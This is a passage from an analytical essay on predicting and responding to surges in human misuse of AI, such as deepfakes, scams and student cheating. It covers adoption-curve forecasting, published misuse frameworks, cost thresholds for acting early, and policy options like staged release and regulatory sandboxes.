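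If attempts at a hypothetical scam double every three months and people's growing caution halves the success rate every three months, the number of victims stays the same. If caution takes six months to halve the success rate, the number of victims doubles every six months. Adaptation can therefore slow a surge without stopping it, and someone looking only at victims would underestimate how fast attempts were growing.

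People can adapt in time when they know about a threat, can avoid it without much trouble, and encounter mild versions first. Political fakes meet these conditions fairly well. Voters have heard of deepfakes, videos from unknown sources are easy to ignore, and early fakes were clumsy enough to serve as practice. The essay argues that weak computer security could improve too, because most people have never had a strong reason to fix it. A reader commenting on the essay objects that many people have no idea how realistic AI text and video have become, so they don't know they need to be cautious.

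The essay names secrecy, concentration and suddenness as the conditions in which adaptation fails. If only one group has a new ability and nobody else knows it exists, others cannot adapt to it, although wide use would soon reveal it. Two other conditions matter for the harms considered here. First, victims can protect themselves by adapting only when the harm needs their cooperation, as a scam needs somebody to believe it and pay. A sexual deepfake does its damage through other people, whatever its target does, and removing every photograph of oneself from the internet is too great a burden. Second, people learn from small harms, so they have no chance to practise against a weapon whose first use kills thousands.

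In those cases institutions have to prepare without waiting for experience. Bernardi and colleagues divide these preparations into avoiding the harmful use, defending against it and repairing the damage. For elections, they suggest checking that social media accounts belong to real people, labelling where content comes from and, in extreme cases, rerunning the vote. Rerunning the vote could have been a response to a fake released two days before polling, which leaves too little time for the other measures.

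Caution can also do harm. Simon and Altay cite a review of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. If voters respond to deepfakes by doubting everything, they will also doubt a genuine recording of a politician taking a bribe, or a bystander's video of police violence. The number of successful deepfakes would stay low and would not reflect this harm.

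## Predicting which harms will jump, and deciding when to act

We can easily explain in hindsight why Grok's images spread in days and why the expected election deepfakes did not appear, but an institution needs to tell such cases apart beforehand. The mechanisms behind them suggest six questions to ask about any new kind of misuse.

1. How many people already want to do it? The best evidence is the number who do it by an older method. Most American high school students cheated before ChatGPT, and people were asking strangers for Photoshopped nudes long before AI could make them.
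2. How alike are their thresholds? If would-be misusers have similar budgets, skills and worries, a falling barrier brings them in together.
3. Is one barrier left, and is a release about to remove it? One way to check is to suppose that the AI part of the job became free and perfect, and then list what people would still lack.
4. Can would-be imitators see others doing it?
5. Could offenders swamp enforcement? Staff can compare the number of cases they can handle with the number they would face if, say, a tenth of the people who want to do it started.
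6. How long will the harm take to appear in records, and how long will the institution then need to respond?

If few people want to do it, or if another barrier would still stop them, a jump is unlikely whatever the other answers are. Visibility and weak enforcement only speed up the spread of a practice that people can already take up. The answer to the sixth question determines whether the spread is abrupt for a particular institution, but doesn't affect how fast the harm spreads.

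### Three published schemes

Researchers have published several schemes for judging whether people will misuse an AI capability. Phone scams that use cloned voices are a good example for comparing three of them.

Ovadya and Whittlestone describe three stages of adoption: awareness, deployment and sustained use. Scammers first have to notice that voice cloning could help them, and one who works for a gang may have to persuade a boss. Deployment is easier if the tool fits an existing routine. Phone scams already have callers and scripts, so scammers can use a cloned voice without changing the plan, and in 2019 scammers in the United States could easily make a call appear to come from a relative's number. Sustained use depends on whether the method makes money and whether scammers can tell that it does.

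*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts the evidence about misuse, rather than its causes, into three stages: plausibility (whether a system can do something at all), performance (how well it does it compared with existing tools) and observed use (whether people do it). A system can be good at a harmful task that nobody uses it for. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers sent letters written by humans and by AI to 7,132 American state legislators, who answered the AI letters only a few per cent less often. This suggests that faking public opinion this way would probably work, but the experiment couldn't show whether anybody was doing it.

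According to Lukošiūtė and Swanda, attackers adopt an AI tool when it cuts costs, lets them attack more victims at once, needs little skill, or helps them get past defences. The damage then depends on who the attackers are, whether the attack is new, and whether the tool widens the pool of attackers. Voice cloning does well on the adoption factors, but so did AI-written phishing emails, and no surge in phishing followed.

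Lukošiūtė and Swanda also describe a threat that hardly materialised: adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that software misreads them. The 2013 paper that introduced them has more than 18,000 citations, yet by early 2025 Lukošiūtė and Swanda could find no documented case of an attacker using the mathematical technique behind them to cause harm in a working system. People who wanted to fool a camera used simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

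Ovadya and Whittlestone's scheme is the most useful of the three for predicting a jump, because it includes the barriers that remain once the tool exists. Goldstein and Sastry's is better for identifying missing evidence. None of the schemes includes an estimate of how many people want to do the harm, or covers whether users recruit others or overwhelm enforcement. They are therefore better for predicting whether a misuse will happen than how fast it will spread.

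### Scoring the cases

The table shows the answers to the first five questions for the cases in the earlier sections. "Yes" counts as two points, "partly" or "unknown" as one, and "no" as none.

| Misuse | Many want to | Similar thresholds | Last barrier gone | Visible to imitators | Enforcement swamped | Points | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes with Grok on X | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Partly | 8 | 14-fold rise between two nine-day periods |
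| Handing in AI text | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | 7 | From 3% to 12% of students in two years |
| Writing scam messages with AI | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Partly | Partly | 7 | Half of one company's detected spam within two and a half years |
| Deceptive election deepfakes | Partly | Unknown | No | Yes | Partly | 5 | Few in 2024, no measured effect |
| Using AI to collect stolen money | Yes | Unknown | No | No | Partly | 4 | Little sign of it |

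The ranking fits the outcomes, which is unsurprising because the questions come from the same cases. With five questions and five cases, some set of weights would fit almost any outcome. Several answers are also matters of judgement, and nobody has measured the thresholds in most of the rows.

A fairer test would use the answers people would have given before the outcome was known. In early 2023 most people would probably have said that ChatGPT had removed the last barrier to handing in AI text. That answer would have given this misuse eight points, the same as Grok, and suggested a surge within months. A year after the launch, only 3% of British undergraduates admitted to handing in AI text. The barriers that remained, such as the students' own standards, are hard to see from outside. For other rows, the right answers were available early. Research had already shown that spammers depended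 on a few banks, and several researchers said in 2023 that election deepfakes would struggle to reach voters.

The questions can also be used to identify a possible future jump. If a cheap tool reliably passed banks' identity checks, the score in the bottom row would rise by two points at once, and by more if sellers advertised the tool openly. Writing down this prediction now, along with the evidence that would refute it, would test the questions better than past cases can.

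### Why early figures do not settle it

An institution might prefer to ignore the questions and track adoption instead. Suppose 0.1% of a population has taken up a new kind of misuse, and that share doubles monthly at first. Use follows a logistic curve, but nobody knows whether its ceiling is 5% or 80%.

| Months | Use if the ceiling is 5% | Use if the ceiling is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
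| 3 | 0.70% | 0.79% |
| 6 | 2.8% | 5.9% |
| 9 | 4.6% | 31% |
| 12 | 4.9% | 67% |

After three months, a survey of 1,000 people would find about seven users in one case and eight in the other. It would need around 35,000 people for its margin of error to be as small as that gap. Even a survey that large could not reliably tell the two cases apart, because the doubling time is also uncertain. A curve heading for 80% would also be at 0.70% after three months if its initial doubling time were two days longer.

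Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020) prove in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* that this problem is general. Forecasters who rely on adoption data alone need to see roughly N^(2/3) adopters before they can estimate N, the number of people who will eventually adopt. For a million eventual users, that is about 10,000. A practice that starts with one person and doubles monthly reaches 10,000 people after about 13 months and grows fastest after about 20, so forecasters have to wait until about two thirds of the way to peak growth.

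When imitation drives adoption, Baek and colleagues show that its strength is easy to estimate from early data, so early figures are a reasonable guide to how fast a misuse is spreading but a poor guide to how many people will eventually take it up. Forecasters can estimate that total earlier if advertising or news brings in a large share of users, or if they know something about the number of potential users from another source. The number of people who already do the harm by older methods is therefore especially useful.

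Forecasts from short series also tend to underestimate how far adoption will spread. Van den Bulte and Lilien's *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (1997) examined twelve innovations and found that the Bass model's estimate of the eventual number of adopters was often close to the number at the last observation. In simulations with conditions like those in marketing, that estimate could be 20% too low and the estimated imitation rate 30% too high. Estimates from more flexible versions of the model drifted more as data were added. An official who refitted the curve every few months would keep concluding that a misuse was about to level off.

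In *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell* (2019), the fitted market ceiling for solar power in one country was about 3 gigawatts, close to what people had already installed and half the minimum target. The study calls this estimate trivial because a ceiling can be estimated only once growth has started to slow.

Knowing why people adopt a technology can help predict its spread better than an adoption curve does. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* found that the Bass curve was off by 47%, while a model of households deciding whether to buy now or later was off by 16%. Comparable data on misusers would be hard to get, since few will describe their costs and plans.

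Before a product launches, forecasters have no adoption data to fit a curve to. They rely instead on managers' judgement, figures from similar products, or Bayesian methods, which start from a guess and revise it as data arrive (*Predicting future insurance markets*, 2026). For misuse, the closest equivalent to a similar product is often an older form of the same harm.

### How forecasts of misuse have done

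Few people have made forecasts about AI misuse that anyone can check. Political Wire's *Will deepfakes disrupt the midterm elections* (2018) describes one, a bet the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof made in June 2018 that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world by the end of the year. To count, the video had to get more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* found no credible evidence that deepfakes had any impact on that year's American midterms.

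Later warnings were harder to refute, because a warning that something "could" happen is consistent with it happening or not. In April 2024, *AI deepfakes could decide the election in November, experts warn* (Hetzner, 2024) pointed out that 44,000 votes in three states had decided the previous presidential election. In December, *What happened to the 'AI election'?* (Parsons, 2024) found little clear evidence that AI had had an impact, though some experts thought it was too early to tell.

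Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was more definite, forecasting in *Impact of AI on cyber threat* (January 2024) that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, though unevenly. That year the centre handled 430 incidents, up 16% from 371, according to its *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*. A year later, Jarnecki (2025) noted that "highly significant" incidents had risen by 50%. The forecast got the direction right, but it did not include the size of the increase, and neither figure shows how much of the rise AI caused. In May 2025 the NCSC extended the forecast to 2027 in similar terms.

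The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 as correct, according to its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). Two were about misuse, and both were graded "partial". One was that regulators would investigate an AI media company over misuse in the 2024 American election, which had not happened when the report graded it. The other was that an AI-driven cyberattack would lead to an emergency debate at NATO or the UN. The UN Security Council did discuss AI risks, but the report did not establish that any attack had prompted the discussion. A stricter grader would probably have marked both predictions as wrong.

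A larger forecasting exercise suggests why jumps are hard to predict. In 2022, 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting contests) answered questions about global threats. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results for the first 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level by then. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, that nothing would change and that current trends would continue. Those rules do well because most things change slowly, but they are no use for predicting a harm that jumps.

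Developers may also be overlooking malicious use. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared the risks that developers list when they publish models with the harms in the AI Incident Database. Malicious use accounted for over 22% of the recorded harms, but only 4% of the risks that developers listed and 17% of those that researchers listed. Journalists' preference for crime stories may explain some of the fivefold gap between recorded harms and developers' lists, but probably not all of it.

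### The cost of acting early and the cost of acting late

An institution can't wait for a confident forecast, but it may not need one. Suppose that a university can redesign its assessments now at a cost C. If it waits and the misuse surges, it will have to redesign them anyway and will also suffer a loss L. If it waits and no surge comes, it pays nothing. Where P is the probability of a surge, acting now costs less on average if:

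P > C / (C + L)

If the redesign costs $200,000 and responding late would cost $800,000 more, the university should act if it thinks a surge is at least 20% likely. A tipping point lowers that threshold because cheating is then much harder to reverse once it is common, as in the invented faculty. If the tipping point raised the extra cost to $1.8 million, the university should act at 10%. It doesn't need to know whether the probability is 30% or 60%, because it should act in both cases.

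The formula treats all late responses alike, but the loss depends on how late the response is. For the misuse that is heading for 80%, the next table shows how many people are already involved when a countermeasure takes effect, depending on how long the institution needs and when it starts.

| Response time | Start in month 3 | Start in month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.6% | 11% |
| 4 months | 11% | 45% |
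| 12 months | 78% | 80% |

An institution that needs four months to respond does much worse if it waits until month six, when a survey could tell the two curves apart. One that needs a year gains almost nothing by starting earlier, because its response will come too late in either case. Its best option is to shorten its response time before the harm appears.

### Slowing the technology down

Governments and developers can also slow the spread of the technology while they learn about its harms. The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled how fast a society should do this. Every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may also have harmful uses that nobody has discovered yet. If such a "disaster" occurs, the sectors using the new technology suffer damage, and some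 of them can't switch back. A sector should switch when:

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g_N)]

O and N are the quality of the old and new technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is its yearly arrival rate if so, and η is the chance that the sector is stuck with the new technology afterwards. The brackets hold what a stuck sector loses from then on, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the damage δ exceeds what the new technology still produces. ρ is society's discount rate, and g_O and g_N are the technologies' growth rates.

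Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so μ falls over time. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20% initial probability of a disaster that would take 20 years on average to arrive and cause damage of one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%. In their example, sectors should switch to the new technology one after another, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. The last sectors should switch after about 40 years if the technology raises annual output growth from 2% to 2.6%, and after almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

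In the model, a faster-improving technology should take longer to reach the riskiest sectors because the damage from misuse grows with the technology's abilities. Faster growth still brings the first uses forward, since the formula implies that the safest sectors should switch after about nine years in the fast case and 18 in the slow one.

Private firms would adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, and they would adopt in the wrong order if they bear the least damage from the most harmful uses. A uniform tax slows all adoption without changing that order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors can adopt freely while high-damage ones must wait until a set date. Such a rule could have let xAI sell image editing to designers while keeping it out of replies to strangers' photographs.

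The model is a poor guide to timing for most AI misuse. It assumes that a regulator controls who adopts the technology, but millions of people already have the tools. The example produces a timescale of decades because it assumes a 20-year wait for the disaster, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain such values are. They also assume that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, though they accept that early use could speed up learning. If it does, running a small trial is better than waiting a long time.

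A lack of reported misuse is also not a reliable sign of safety, because when misuse takes a long time to detect, the reports may not have arrived yet. Ovadya and Whittlestone add that a capability nobody has misused yet could be at any stage on the path to harm, including one easy-to-use product away from widespread use.

### Shortening the response

Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling the technology will work less well as more developers become able to build advanced models. They therefore recommend investing in adaptation, which means reducing the harm that a given capability does once it has spread. Adaptation is a cycle in which society identifies and assesses the risks, works out possible responses, puts them in place and checks whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle.

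Each step takes time, and each can be shortened. Information about a risk can arrive long before the first incident. Reports on computing power indicate where new capabilities are likely to appear, tests before release show what a model can do, and usage data show where people are applying it. Bernardi and colleagues cite two American research agencies that invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to get better at finding software vulnerabilities. Developers can also gain time through staged release, giving a model to a small group first and widening access gradually.

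Acting on a risk is often harder than recognizing it. Society took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues attribute such delays to a lack of shared understanding, weak institutions and poor international coordination. A university that discovers chatbot cheating within a month of its start may still spend a year in committee meetings before it responds.

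One remedy is to agree on the response and its trigger beforehand. In the example with two ceilings, the university could prepare new assessments, survey 1,000 students in the sixth month and introduce the assessments if more than 4% report the misuse. If the ceiling is either 5% or 80% and students answer honestly, this rule will be wrong 1–2% of the time. If the ceiling is 80%, the prepared assessments could take effect a month after the survey, when 11% of students were involved, instead of a year after it, when nearly all eventual users would have started. The university would pay for the preparation even if the surge never came, but this should cost much less than changing every course.

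A possible biological attack has no adoption curve to survey, so the trigger for action has to be a test of the models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates by 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 general forecasters of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They also estimated how that risk would change if models passed particular tests, or if governments and companies adopted particular safeguards. Experts expected the risk to rise substantially if models passed. Regulators could use such forecasts to decide in advance which safeguards a test result should trigger. The forecasts are still only opinions about events that have not happened, as is the 62% chance of a major AI-driven disaster by 2050 that the median expert gave in the institute's 2026 findings. *Forecasting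 Major Risks from AI*, also from the institute, defines such a disaster as one that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

A badly chosen trigger can be worse than none. A rule tied to the number of AI-related reports to the CyberTipline would have triggered action in 2025 because of Amazon's false alarms. A trigger should be based on something staff can check by hand, such as a random sample of cases, and any measure it triggers should lapse after a fixed period unless new evidence supports it.

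### The case for waiting

Acting early can mean acting against the wrong threat. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s American officials worried that publishing the source code for encryption would help the Soviet Union break into US networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide from the police. Measures aimed at the Soviet threat would have done little about this, and some would have denied encryption to people who needed it.

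Restrictions also affect legitimate users, a problem Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They think limiting an AI capability is justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is great and there is a way to target the misuse. The tradeoff is especially hard for hacking tools because restricting them could leave networks less safe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. By contrast, few legitimate users lose anything when a social network stops strangers from using AI to undress people in photographs.

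Waiting makes most sense when the developer can respond quickly and the harm is reversible. X could have changed Grok within hours, so it would have lost little by launching the feature to a small group and watching how they used it before deciding whether to expand. It had less reason to launch to everybody and wait for complaints, because the people in the pictures could not undo the harm. A developer can't take back published weights, but it can delay their release by a month without losing much, so it should do any testing it intends to do first.
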